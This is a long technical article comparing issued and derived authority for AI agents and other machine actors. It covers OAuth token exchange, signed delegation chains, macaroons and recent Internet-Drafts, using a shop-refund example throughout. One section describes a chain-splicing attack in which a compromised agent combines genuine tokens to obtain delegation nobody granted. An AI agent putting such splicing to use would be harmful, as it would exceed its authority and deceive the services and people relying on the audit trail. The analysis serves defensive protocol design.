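# Issued and derived authority in access control for machine actors

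## What it means to issue or derive authority

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with which people and programs may do what to which resources, such as reading a file, changing a record or moving money. It was first developed for computers shared by several users, but it now also has to cover machine actors. These are software or devices that act on resources, such as AI agents, automated workflows, bots and robots. A machine actor is often technically able to do far more than its owner wants, so someone has to decide its authority, meaning what it is allowed to do.

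There are two broad ways to give a machine actor authority. Under issued authority, an issuer grants a right to a particular actor, and anyone who wants to pass on a narrower version must ask the issuer. Under derived authority, an actor that already holds some authority can create a narrower version itself, without a new decision by the issuer. A verifier can trace that version back to its root, which is the key, secret or first grant it originally came from. Advocates of derivation argue that it suits machines that act faster than people can supervise them. Judging that claim requires knowing which steps don't involve the issuer, and writers use the word "derived" for quite different things.

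### Lists and tickets

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization establishes whether that party may have what it asks for. A correct password shows that the user is Doe, but the system must still check whether Doe may open the payroll file.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, picture each resource behind a wall with one door and a guard. The guard can check each visitor's identifier against a list of authorized users, called an access control list. Alternatively, the visitor can carry an unforgeable ticket that the guard only has to recognise. This ticket, called a capability, names a resource and grants the right to use it.

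The word "capability" dates to 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT used it in their design for a hypothetical supervisor program for computers that ran many jobs at once. According to the historical chapter *Early Capability Architectures*, every process in their design had a list of capabilities, each naming an object and the permitted operations on it, such as reading or writing. A process could create a subordinate process, which started with an empty list, and copy capabilities into that list. It could copy only capabilities it held itself, and it could reduce their access rights when it did so, a rule that derived authority still follows today. Programmers could use this to debug a faulty procedure where it had nothing valuable to destroy. The supervisor carried out the copying, but it applied the rule without making a fresh judgement about whether the subordinate deserved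 the right.

Lists and tickets differ most when somebody wants to pass access on. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who has put Bob on the list for one of her files. Bob wants Carol to read it too, so he has to ask Alice. If Alice is away, Bob can wait or, more likely, lend Carol his login. The report calls the loan impersonation rather than delegation, because the system can no longer tell Carol from Bob and nobody can cut off Carol without cutting off Bob. Even when Alice does add Carol, the log records Alice's change but not Bob's request.

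Saltzer and Schroeder point out that once Doe gives Smith a capability, or ticket, Smith can copy it to others without Doe's permission or knowledge. Doe would then have to search the whole system to find out who can reach the file, whereas an access control list would show this directly. One remedy they describe is a counter that rises with each further step in the chain. The processor refuses anything beyond a set depth, such as three. MIT's CTSS, an early time-sharing system, did this in software with a limit of two.

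Most real systems, they add, combine lists and tickets: a guard with a list deals with people and gives them temporary tickets, which faster guards further down then accept. A modern authorization server does much the same over a network. It is an online service that decides on requests for tokens and issues them. A token here is a signed digital statement of what its holder may do. Issued authority therefore already uses tickets as well as access control lists, and its distinguishing feature is that one party hands out the tickets.

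### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) makes the best-known argument for capabilities through a story set some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX. To allow that, the company's programmers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory.

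The billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. Because the compiler had its license, the operating system let it write, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

The user had no right to touch that file, yet the operating system broke none of its rules. Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds each inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write output files in other directories, but users have good reasons to want them there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote that code, and some users might have legitimate access there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise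 the compiler whenever a new one was added. The code for writing debugging output was correct until the compiler received its license, and nobody could have seen the problem without examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its license, with no way to state which one it meant to use for a given file. Authority that an actor can use merely because of who it is, without naming the grant it relies on, is now called ambient authority. Tymshare first tried a new system call that let a program "switch hats" between the two authorities. Soon some applications needed more than two, and some of the authority they needed had nothing to do with files. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. The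 compiler would have to select a capability whenever it wrote to a file, and the user could not give it one for the billing file because the user had none.

This is one anecdote, which Hardy himself calls "nearly true", and he was an architect at Key Logic, the firm behind a capability-based operating system. But the logic does not depend on the details, and it applies to machine actors with little adjustment. Enthusiasts tend to overlook a limit that Bucci and colleagues note: a single delegation covering many resources brings the problem back, because its holder must again name the particular resource separately from the permission. Their remedy is for the holder to create a narrower delegation for that one resource and use it in the request.

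### One refund, two procedures

Suppose a shop's manager lets an orchestrating agent, a program that splits a job into parts and assigns them, issue refunds of up to $200 per order until the end of the day. One customer is due a $60 refund. The orchestrating agent assigns it to a sub-agent, which calls a payment service to move the money. The payment service is also the enforcement point, the component that checks a request and its token and allows or refuses the action.

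| Step | Issued at every step | Derived as a signed chain |
|---|---|---|
| The manager lets the orchestrating agent issue refunds | The authorization server issues it a token | A root issuer, which may be the same server, issues it a token |
| The orchestrating agent hands over the $60 refund | An agent asks the server; the server decides and issues a narrower token | The orchestrating agent signs a narrower token itself |
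| The sub-agent calls the payment service | The sub-agent presents the server's token | The sub-agent presents the chain of tokens |
| The payment service checks the request | It relies on the server's word | It checks every link back to the root issuer's key |

The columns differ at the handover. In the issued version, the server takes part again. OAuth, a standard framework for issuing tokens, has a procedure for this called token exchange. In the derived version, the server may be offline or may never have a record of the sub-agent.

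Both versions share an older requirement. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that someone who shares access must first learn the recipient's proper identifier by a path outside the system, such as when the recipient "shouts it down the hall". The orchestrating agent likewise needs a trustworthy way to learn which key belongs to the sub-agent. Otherwise it may obtain or sign a valid token for the wrong program.

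The handover gets harder when it crosses a company boundary. *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026) opens with an example in which a person asks an agent to arrange a car rental. The agent engages a second agent from a different company, and that agent calls the rental service. The service is then dealing with software run by an organization the customer has no relationship with, and it has no proof that the authority came from the customer. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Such a draft expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it, and an individual's draft has no standing as an adopted standard. Much of the recent writing on authority for AI agents consists of Internet-Drafts.

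### Three uses of "derived"

Windley (2026), in *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI*, uses "derived" to describe where authority comes from. He contrasts standing authority, which an identity keeps until someone changes it, with delegated authority, which is "explicitly derived from another principal" and limited by purpose, context and time. (A principal is a person or other entity to whom a system grants rights.) For example, an orchestrating agent may issue refunds because the manager may, and only for the job the manager had in mind. This definition does not specify who produces the token, so an authorization server that issues a fresh token for each handover fully satisfies it. Windley also holds that delegation cannot rely on tokens alone and needs a policy check at each action, which puts his position closer to issued authority than his use of "derived" suggests.

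*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) defines a derived token as one that a holder makes from a token it already has. The holder is the actor to whom a token belongs and who can prove this with a private key. The holder can make the new token without contacting the root issuer. The new token carries equal or less authority, which the technical literature calls attenuation, and the parent token limits the depth of the chain and the lifetime of its children. In the refund example, the orchestrating agent reduces "any order up to $200" to "this order, $60" and signs. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, and the task force has not endorsed its version of 15 June 2026. Niyikiza works at Tenuo, a firm that develops a system of this kind.

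McPhillips (2026), in *AgentEnvelope*, uses "derived" in another sense, to describe a key that a program computes. The customer holds a root secret. Software combines a secret descended from that root with an exact description of an action, here a refund on this order this afternoon, to compute the signing key for that action. A different order number gives a different key. The payment service checks the signature against a public record of the action and never sees the secret. McPhillips therefore writes that "authority is derived, not issued". *AgentEnvelope* is also an individual Internet-Draft, from August 2026, and McPhillips's firm, BlackBox Engineering, publishes the software. His revision of 31 August keeps the contrast with credentials from a central authority and adds a separate notion of legitimacy, which concerns whether a cryptographically valid authority is still admissible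 under current facts and policy.

Taken literally, the slogan fits signed chains badly. Niyikiza's chain starts with a root token, and a root issuer has to verify the agent's identity and the authority it requests before signing that token. Holders derive further grants only after this first one is issued. The slogan fits key derivation better, since no server has to sign a permission for each action, but somebody still decides who may use the root secret and for which actions. An orchestrating agent without that secret cannot compute the sub-agent's key alone. In McPhillips's procedure for such cases, the agent sends a signed request and a verifier checks it against limits that an issuer signed beforehand, so the system still involves a form of issuing at its edge. The manager's decision comes first in either design. The dispute is mainly about the later steps, especially whether anyone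 besides the orchestrating agent should have a say when it delegates the refund.

### Issued authority can be narrow

People who argue for derivation often criticize ambient authority and then conclude that derivation is better than issuing in general. The unsigned notes *Ambient vs Derived Authority*, which draw on a talk by Niyikiza, contrast permission that follows from an agent's identity with permission that a capability carries for one task. In their example, a car owner can give the valet the full key or a key that starts one car, caps its speed, leaves the trunk locked and stops working after two hours. The example illustrates narrow authority well, but it doesn't settle who cuts the key, which could be the owner or a locksmith whom the owner has to telephone each time.

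An authorization server can issue a token for one $60 refund on one order, valid for five minutes. It can also require proof of possession, a fresh signature showing that the presenter controls the key bound to the token. The sub-agent would have to present that token to act, and the token would name the order, so the authority would not be ambient. By contrast, the Tymshare compiler's license covered a whole directory and applied to every file the compiler opened there, without ever having to appear in a request.

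Deriving a token does not necessarily narrow its authority. Niyikiza's rules require equal or lesser authority, so an orchestrating agent could pass on all of its authority to make refunds that afternoon and the chain would still verify. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of least privilege holds that every program should run with the fewest privileges its job requires, but both a server issuing a token and a holder deriving one can ignore it. A fair comparison therefore sets a narrow derived token against an equally narrow issued one. The two then differ in the server's involvement at each handover, which adds overhead but might catch errors.

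## The case for keeping an issuer at every step

The best reason for keeping an issuer involved is that some facts relevant to a handover arise only after the first grant, and the agent making the handover often has no way to get them. The orchestrating agent in the refund example has its own token and the customer's request, but it may have no record that another sub-agent refunded the same order an hour ago, or that an engineer withdrew the chosen sub-agent this morning because it kept paying the wrong people. An authorization server that handles every handover can track both and refuse to issue the $60 token.

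Jeff Lombardo, a security architect at Amazon Web Services, made a similar argument on the OAuth working group's mailing list in March 2026, in a message that Chiradeep Chhaya (2026) quotes in his reply. Lombardo wrote that agents decide how to reach a result as they go, so a server can seldom know at the start which other agents a token will serve. He concluded that accepting or refusing each later exchange is a risk decision for the server.

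A central server also makes policy easier to change. If the manager lowers the limit from $200 to $100 at noon, the server can apply the new limit to the next handover, whereas an agent with a signed chain can keep passing on narrower versions of the old $200 grant until that grant expires or someone revokes it. The payment service is also simpler, because it needs no code to compare each token in a chain with the one before. How much a shop benefits depends on how it sets up its server, because the standard for exchanging tokens requires little.

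### Trading one token for another

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, usually cited as RFC 8693, sets out the procedure. Unlike the Internet-Drafts on AI agents, it is a Proposed Standard, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) approved after public review. A client sends the authorization server one or two existing tokens and asks for a new one. The subject token identifies the party on whose behalf the client is asking, and the optional actor token identifies the party that will act.

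For the refund, the orchestrating agent is the client. Its subject token is the one it received when the manager put it in charge of refunds, and its actor token identifies the sub-agent. It also tells the server that the new token is for the payment service and asks for a scope, a list of short strings such as "refund" whose meaning each service defines. The server authenticates the orchestrating agent, validates both tokens and applies its own policy. It must refuse if either token is invalid or unacceptable under that policy. If it agrees, it signs a new token with contents along these lines:

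```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.shop.example",
  "sub": "manager",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "refund",
  "exp": 1790000300,
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrating-agent" }
  }
}
```

The subject ("sub") is still the manager. The outer "act" claim, short for actor, identifies the sub-agent as the current actor, and the inner one identifies the orchestrating agent as an earlier actor. The payment service is the audience ("aud"), so other services should reject the token. The token limits the refund to $60 on one order only if the shop defines a scope for that limit. A request without an actor token leads to impersonation. This is like Carol borrowing Bob's login, except that the server permits it.

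The reason to involve an issuer is that the server decides what to grant, and the standard leaves most of that decision open. The new token may be narrower than the old one, but it does not have to be. The exchange also does not link the two tokens, so renewing or revoking the first need not affect the second. In the standard's example of delegation, the server accepts a subject token with fifty seconds left and issues a new token that lasts an hour. Jones and colleagues expect each organization to settle these matters for itself. Under Niyikiza's rules for signed chains, by contrast, the parent token limits how long its children last. A server can therefore be stricter than any chain, but if it is careless it can also issue a validly signed token that widens an agent's authority.

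The server also records only the handovers that agents make through it. The access tokens in the standard's examples are bearer tokens, which anyone who has a copy can use. An orchestrating agent could therefore skip the exchange and pass its own token to the sub-agent, and the server would have no record of the handover. Requiring proof of possession makes this harder, but the standard leaves that choice to each organization too.

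### What the "act" claim leaves out

The nested "act" claims only identify actors, so they are not a chain of authority of the kind Niyikiza proposes. The standard gives no meaning to an expiry time or an audience inside an "act" claim. When a service decides whether to allow a request, it must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only".

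Suppose a faulty rule causes the server to issue the sub-agent a token for a $500 refund, although the orchestrating agent's limit was $200. The payment service cannot detect the mistake because the inner "act" claim names the orchestrating agent but does not include its limit. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), engineers at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, criticize the claim for this omission in their individual Internet-Draft, *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*. They add that the authorization server writes the claim alone, without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that delegated. The draft proposes a new "delegation_chain" claim in response.

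The standard's rule helps the shop keep a single policy. If each service drew its own conclusions from the list of earlier actors, two services could treat the same token differently. In the issuer's model, the server is supposed to have weighed that history already, but if it gets this wrong, the payment service has no second check to catch the mistake.

### Chain splicing

On 26 February 2026 Chhaya reported a weakness in token exchange to the OAuth working group. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (2026) explains the weakness with several invented cases. In one, set in a hospital, Dr. Patel in oncology lets a clinical notes agent use a lab results agent, and Dr. Kim in radiology separately lets an imaging agent use a report generator.

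An attacker who controls the clinical notes agent sends the server Dr. Patel's token as the subject token and the report generator's credential as the actor token. The attacker may have found that credential in shared logs, or may also control the report generator and have obtained the credential by making it log in. Both tokens are genuine, and RFC 8693 does not require the server to check that they come from the same delegation. The server therefore signs a token under which the report generator acts for Dr. Patel, although neither doctor arranged this.

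The write-up is an analysis of the standard's text, done with help from AI tools, and reports no attack on a running system. It cites a real flaw in Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, as a precedent. Lombardo objected that the flaw came from unsigned tokens and a missing check on which customer's data the tokens were for. Chhaya conceded that the connection was weaker than he had first suggested.

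The rule that services should not rely on earlier actors is only a partial defence of the standard. A service that follows the rule grants nothing because of the inner names, although an auditor might still blame the wrong agent. But the spliced token names the report generator as the current actor, which services are supposed to consider. If the records service gives the report generator rights that it denies the clinical notes agent, the splice could affect access as well as the audit trail.

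RFC 8693 already contains a partial remedy, an optional "may_act" claim that identifies who may act for the subject. If Dr. Patel's token named only the lab results agent, a server that enforced the claim would refuse the splice. But agents often discover mid-job which helper they need. Ayesha Dissanayaka, who co-wrote a draft on agents that act for users, pointed out in the same email exchange that listing every possible helper in advance could make tokens enormous and would require perfect foresight.

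She and Chhaya also discussed requiring the subject token's audience to match the actor. He thought this would block the basic attack, but that the compromised agent could get around it by first requesting a new token from the server, addressed to the report generator. Unless the server checks whether this agent may pass Dr. Patel's authority to the report generator, the server itself does the splicing.

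The repair therefore depends on the server assessing a particular handover, which somewhat strengthens the case for keeping an issuer. It also means that involving a server achieves little if nobody has specified what it should check. Chhaya wrote that he knew of no mainstream authorization server that validated the integrity of delegation chains. Lombardo agreed that implementers needed more security guidance, but he doubted that the standard needed more mandatory rules and wanted any standard chain of actors to be defined in a separate draft.

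Signed receipts are the other main proposal. At each exchange, the server signs a short statement of which agent delegated to which, when, and with what rights. Services and auditors can verify the statement later without calling the server. A receipt shows that the server approved a handover, so it is of limited use if the server doesn't check handovers before approving them. Chhaya would put the check first because it stops a splice as it happens. Chhaya regards receipts as a complement that matters most in heavily audited fields such as healthcare and finance.

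### A server that makes the call itself

Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, takes the issuer's role further than token exchange does. His delegation server issues the tokens, keeps the underlying passwords and keys, and carries out the actions. The document is an individual Internet-Draft from July 2026, and Sweeney is principal engineer at cred.ninja, which is building a system of this kind. If the shop's payment provider accepts only an ordinary API key, a secret string that opens the whole account, the refund would go as follows:

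1. The manager connects the payment account to the delegation server, which stores the API key in a vault, and sets rules for its use.
2. The orchestrating agent generates a new key pair when it starts. It identifies itself to the server with a signed statement that lasts five minutes at most, and it does not have to register beforehand.
3. The agent asks for permission to perform named operations on named resources. The server can send the manager a request for approval before it issues a delegation token. The token contains a reference to the API key but never the key itself.
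4. To hand over the $60 refund, the orchestrating agent asks for a second token for the sub-agent. The server checks that the requested rights are a strict subset of the first token's rights. It then signs a receipt that identifies both tokens, both agents and the narrowed rights.
5. The sub-agent sends the server its refund request, its token and a proof of possession. The server checks the token's signature and expiry, the proof, and whether the token covers this refund.
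6. The server takes the API key from the vault, calls the payment provider and returns only the provider's response.

Sweeney recommends that delegation tokens last 15 minutes and that chains have at most five links, and he forbids any token lifetime over an hour. Because ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse for his purposes, he uses a companion standard that describes permissions in structured fields. His sample token lets an agent list and fetch files in one Google Drive folder, with a limit of ten calls. The call limit is a good argument for his design, because a server that makes every call can easily count them, whereas services that each check a signed chain on their own would have to share a counter.

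Read literally, the strict-subset rule also stops the orchestrating agent from giving the sub-agent all of its own authority, which Niyikiza's rules allow. But a strict subset can still be far more than the task requires. For a $60 refund, an agent with authority over "any order up to $200" could grant "any order up to $199".

The receipts protect against chain splicing better here than in bare token exchange, because the server binds each token to a particular agent's key. A compromised orchestrating agent could copy another agent's credential from a log, but it could not use a token issued to that agent without that agent's private key. It could still ask the server to delegate to an unsuitable agent, and the receipt would record this accurately. The receipts also offer little protection against a dishonest server, because the server alone signs them.

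Sweeney claims that his design eliminates credential theft as a way to attack the agent, since the agent never has the credential. This is fair for the agent's own computer, but the vault becomes a very attractive target. Like Hardy's compiler, the server also has a great deal of authority of its own and takes requests from less trusted programs. A token sent with each request protects the server by specifying the operation, the resource and the stored credential to use. An error in the code that compares the request with the token would bring back the confused deputy problem, possibly for every customer at once.

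Sweeney presents his protocol as an alternative to Niyikiza's, with the same goal but a server involved in every handover. This requires extra calls, but it provides central checks and lets the user quickly revoke a token and everything below it. The approach also works with services that don't support delegation, because the payment provider receives an ordinary request with an ordinary key. With a signed chain, the provider or some component in front of it must be able to process the chain.

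### Credentials for the agent itself

An identity provider can support delegation without being involved in every action. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes an extension to OpenID Connect, the layer on top of OAuth that lets people sign in to one site with an account from another. A provider already issues an ID token that identifies the user. Under the proposal, the user also registers the agent with the provider, and an agent-ID token describes it. A third, the delegation token, refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do and until when. A service that trusts the provider can verify all three.

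The user signs the delegation token, so the provider doesn't decide what the agent may do. It vouches for the identities and gives services one place to check them. This role is much smaller than the one Sweeney gives his server, and it mostly concerns the first grant, from a person to an agent. But credentials can also tell services what an agent is unable to do, which a grant of rights alone would not. South and colleagues imagine a physician's diagnostic agent that can only read text. A telemedicine portal assumes the agent has a physician's full abilities and gives it every record, including a video assessment that it cannot process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the physician overlooks the standard caveat. If the agent's credentials had stated its limitations, the portal could have asked for a human to review the video.

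The paper also considers how people would set the limits. A user might write that an agent may use the folders for one project but none of the financial ones. A language model would translate this into formal rules for the user to correct and approve, and conventional software would enforce them. The paper argues against relying on natural-language instructions alone, because terms such as "sensitive data" are ambiguous and attackers can trick a model into ignoring its instructions.

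A system can ask the user about borderline cases, but South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", where people who get too many requests approve them without reading. This weakens the argument for the issuer that it can bring a person into the decision. If a server asks the manager about every $60 refund, the manager may soon start approving them automatically.

A central provider that handles logins for many sites also creates a privacy risk, because it can log them and connect a user's activity across sites. The record that helps an auditor also lets the provider track the user. South and colleagues discuss an alternative called verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a holder can present without always going through one provider. They note that OpenID Connect has better-tested support for practical matters such as revocation, and they expect combinations of the two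 to work best. These are engineering judgements from a design proposal, not measured results.

### Adoption at the IETF

The IETF's working groups have taken up AI agents but have not settled how agents should narrow their authority. According to the revision history of the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), the steering group approved a new charter for the OAuth working group on 4 June 2026. In a copy of the charter from May, the IETF lists "Complex Delegation" among the group's tasks, which covers new mechanisms or extensions for automated agents that work on behalf of users, including agents that act across several organizations. Two members of the steering group welcomed the topic. A third, Mohamed Boucadair, asked whether the working group meant to work out the specifics of such delegation or explain how to apply the existing OAuth framework.

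Another working group has already adopted a draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which recommends ways for agents to use existing standards instead of a new protocol. The group, WIMSE, deals with the identity of software running across several systems. By 9 September 2026, a working-group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced the original draft. Adoption means that the group will develop the text together, and it is not yet a standard. Kasselman and colleagues worked at Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta when they published the July version, and several of these companies sell identity services. Sweeney observes that the framework identifies a need for concrete delegation mechanics but leaves these to OAuth.

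The OAuth group's work on crossing organizational boundaries is further along. In the IETF's procedure, an agent uses token exchange in its own domain to get a signed grant, presents the grant in another domain to get an access token there, and repeats these steps at each boundary. Sweeney reports that the IETF document was approved for publication in 2026, but notes that the procedure preserves identity from one handover to the next without restricting what each recipient may do.

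Work to fill that gap continues in individual drafts. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that token exchange has no common rules for validating a path of actors across several exchanges, and they define six ways to record such a path. Kumar (2026) stays closer to the existing standard in *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, whose 30 August draft adds no new claims or server endpoints. The agent narrows its authority through token exchange, so the authorization server remains involved whenever an agent passes authority on.

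## The case for chains that holders narrow themselves

An agent that hands over part of its work usually knows how little authority the recipient needs. The orchestrating agent has just read the customer's complaint and knows the shop owes her $42, so it can limit the sub-agent to this customer and $50. An authorization server would have to learn this from the agent before it could set the same limit. Supporters of signed chains argue that the agent may as well set the limit itself, provided others can check that it hasn't granted more authority than it has.

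The payment service can make that check because the chain contains both the orchestrating agent's grant and the narrower one. The service needs only the root issuer's public key to start verifying the signatures, and it can then compare the limits itself. It would catch an error that goes unnoticed in token exchange, such as a $500 token for the sub-agent when the orchestrating agent's limit was $200, but it could not detect a mistake in the root grant.

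If narrowing is easy, agents may also do it more often. When Niyikiza announced his draft to the OAuth working group in June 2026, he described agents that receive authority for a whole workflow and carry it unchanged into every tool call and handover. Developers are more likely to accept this if each narrower token requires another request to a server. Erbsen, Shankar and Taly (2016) make a similar point about people in *Distributed Authorization in Vanadium*. If Bob has no convenient way to let a television play one film from his video account, he may give it his password, which also exposes his viewing history and purchases. They wanted nearby devices to work together without reliable internet access, so that people aren't locked out when a door lock can't reach a server.

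The argument is weaker where a server is always reachable. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) describes its own approach and Sweeney's delegation server as two halves of one design. The limits and hashes in a signed chain let an offline verifier reconstruct information that a server would have directly, and Asor accepts that they are redundant if a server takes part in every handover. The document is an individual Internet-Draft from September 2026. Asor works at Attenu, and the draft's reference software is the attenu-guard library.

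### Earlier designs

The method is much older than AI agents. In the 1990s Ronald Rivest and Butler Lampson designed SDSI, a system in which every participant is a public key and can act as an authority for others. It later merged with a similar effort, SPKI, which RFC 2693 describes. As Erbsen and colleagues explain, a participant in the combined system can sign a certificate that passes a permission to another key. A requester gains access by showing a chain of certificates that leads back to someone on the resource's access control list. Somebody first has to find and assemble the right certificates, and the format lets people combine them in arbitrary ways.

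Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, use a cheaper form of cryptography. A macaroon is a token with a list of restrictions, known as caveats, such as "at most $50" or "before 12:15". It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. The issuer computes the first code from a root key and an identifier for the macaroon. Each caveat then uses the previous code as its key:

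```
sig_0 = HMAC(root_key, identifier)
sig_i = HMAC(sig_(i-1), caveat_i)
```

A holder who adds a caveat passes on the list of caveats and the newest code, but not the earlier codes. The recipient can use the newest code to add another caveat, but cannot remove one without an earlier code, which it cannot compute.

The payment service checks a macaroon by starting from the root key and repeating every step, so it must have that key, which would also let it create new macaroons with no caveats. This does little harm if the service protects only its own refunds, but it is a serious problem if many companies need to check tokens from one issuer. They could send each token back to the issuer for validation, but then every request would again require a call to a server. Erbsen and colleagues note that each service could instead issue its own tokens, which would leave the holder with many credentials.

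Macaroons also offer a partial answer to the best argument for an issuer, that some relevant facts arise only after the first grant. A third-party caveat makes a token valid only if the holder also presents a signed statement, called a discharge, from a service that the caveat names. In one example from Erbsen and colleagues, Bob can use his houseguest credential only within 20 feet of Alice's phone, which gives him discharges that last five minutes. A shop could require a discharge from its order database to show that nobody has already refunded the order. The sub-agent would fetch the discharge, so the payment service still wouldn't have to contact another service, but the refund would depend on the database being online.

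Vanadium, the open-source framework that Erbsen and colleagues describe, combines caveats with public-key signatures. Each device has a key pair and one or more readable names, called blessings. Alice can extend her blessing to her television as "Alice / TV", with caveats that restrict it to her video service between 6 and 9 p.m., and the television can extend that blessing to an app. Each signature covers the whole chain before it, so nobody can take a certificate from one chain and use it in another. The final decision still depends on an access control list of names. A list that admits Alice also admits any device she has blessed, unless the list's owner adds a special ending to exclude delegates.

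Biscuit, another token format, also uses public-key signatures and lets holders narrow tokens offline. Its rules are written in a version of Datalog, a logic language, so every verifier needs software that can evaluate them. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) built a delegation system for AI agents on Biscuit and found that each handover added only 340 to 380 bytes. Niyikiza objects that Biscuit has no built-in depth limit and that people commonly use it as a bearer token. His own draft replaces Datalog with a short list of restrictions that ordinary code can compare.

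### Six conditions for a valid chain

Niyikiza's tokens list the tools that an agent may call and the limits on each tool's arguments, such as the amount and customer for a refund. He requires every chain to satisfy six conditions, which he calls invariants:

1. Delegation authority: the key that signs a child token must be the key bound to its parent, so only the parent's holder can delegate from it.
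2. Depth: a child's depth is its parent's depth plus one. It cannot exceed the chain's maximum, which a holder can lower but not raise.
3. Lifetime: a child cannot expire later than its parent or carry an earlier issue time.
4. Capability: a child can include only tools that its parent includes, with limits on their arguments that are at least as strict.
5. Linkage: a child must contain a hash of its parent, which ties it to that one token.
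6. Proof of possession: whoever presents the last token must sign the request with the key bound to it. The signature covers the tool and the exact arguments.

The capability condition, which matters most, requires that C(child) ⊆ C(parent), where C(T) is the set of all calls that a token T permits and each call consists of a tool and its arguments. A verifier can't list every possible call, so Niyikiza provides rules for comparing limits by type. A child can have a maximum of $50 if its parent's maximum is $500, and it can have a list of two permitted customers if its parent's list includes both. A child can't replace its parent's list of permitted customers with a list of banned ones, because that would permit customers who aren't on the parent's list.

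The verifier must reject any pairing of types that the rules don't explicitly permit. A child that allows only refunds of exactly $20 or $50 would fail under a parent that allows any amount up to $500, because Niyikiza has no rule for checking a list against a range. This rejection is unnecessary, since the child is narrower than the parent, but it is safe.

If a token limits any of a tool's arguments, a child token must name exactly the same arguments, because the enforcement point must reject calls that contain an argument the token doesn't name or omit one it does. If the root token limits only the amount, for example, the orchestrating agent cannot add a limit on the customer unless the root issuer included "customer" with a wildcard, which accepts any value and which a child can replace with a name. This rule prevents an agent from adding an argument that nobody considered, but it requires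 some of the foresight that derivation was supposed to make unnecessary. A root token that places no limits on a tool's arguments avoids the problem, since a child may then add any limits, but the orchestrating agent could call the tool with any arguments.

On the OAuth mailing list, a participant named Neil pointed out that narrowing a token leaves its parent valid. The chain the sub-agent presents includes the orchestrating agent's broader token, so he asked what would stop the sub-agent from replaying that token to another agent. Proof of possession stops this at the payment service, because the sub-agent doesn't have the private key bound to the broader token. But Niyikiza defines that proof for tool calls at an enforcement point, so agents that act on tokens from other agents would need to demand a similar proof.

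### A $42 refund in eight steps

Asor builds on Niyikiza's draft and sets out an eight-step check that an enforcement point runs on each request. Suppose that at noon the shop's server gives the orchestrating agent a root token for refunds of up to $500 each. The token is valid for an hour and has a maximum depth of 3. At 12:10 the agent writes a child token for the sub-agent. The table shows a valid version of the child token and a faulty one.

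| | Root token | Valid child | Faulty child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Orchestrating agent | Sub-agent | Sub-agent |
| Operation | payments.refund | payments.refund | payments.refund |
| Largest refund | $500 | $50 | Not stated |
| Customer | Not stated | C-1042 | C-1042 |
| Expires | 1:00 p.m. | 12:15 p.m. | 12:15 p.m. |
| Depth | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At 12:12 the sub-agent asks the payment service to refund $42 to customer C-1042, and presents the root token and the valid child. The service works through the steps and refuses at the first failure:

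1. It verifies the signature on each token. The root token's signature must match a root key that the service already trusts.
2. It computes a hash of the root token and confirms that the child contains the same value.
3. It checks the depths. The root is at 0 and the child at 1, which is below the maximum of 3.
4. It compares the child's authority with the root's. The operation is the same and $50 is less than $500. The customer limit is new, but Asor lets a child add limits.
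5. It checks the time. Neither token has expired, and the child expires before the root.
6. It has the sub-agent prove that it controls the key bound to the child. Asor uses DPoP, an existing OAuth method for signing requests.
7. It looks for either token on a cached list of withdrawn tokens, if the token refers to one.
8. It compares the request with the child's limits. The amount is under $50 and the customer is C-1042, so the service makes the refund.

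The faulty child passes the first three steps because its signature, hash and depth are valid. It fails at step 4 because the root limits the amount and the child doesn't, and under Asor's rules a missing limit permits any amount. The service refuses the $42 refund even though the root would have allowed it. Software that compared only the limits present in the child would have missed the problem, since the customer limit doesn't conflict with anything in the root.

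This rule catches a missing limit only if the parent token has that limit. If the orchestrating agent had kept the $50 limit but forgotten to name the customer, its token would have been a valid child, and the sub-agent could have refunded any customer. Neither draft limits how many refunds an agent can make with one token.

Asor wants his draft to converge with Niyikiza's, but the two still differ in important ways. Both have a field called "del_max_depth". In Asor's draft, a value of 3 limits the chain to three tokens, which allows two handovers after the root. In Niyikiza's draft, the same value allows three handovers. A DPoP proof covers the web address and type of request but not the amount, whereas in Niyikiza's draft the sub-agent also signs the $42 amount.

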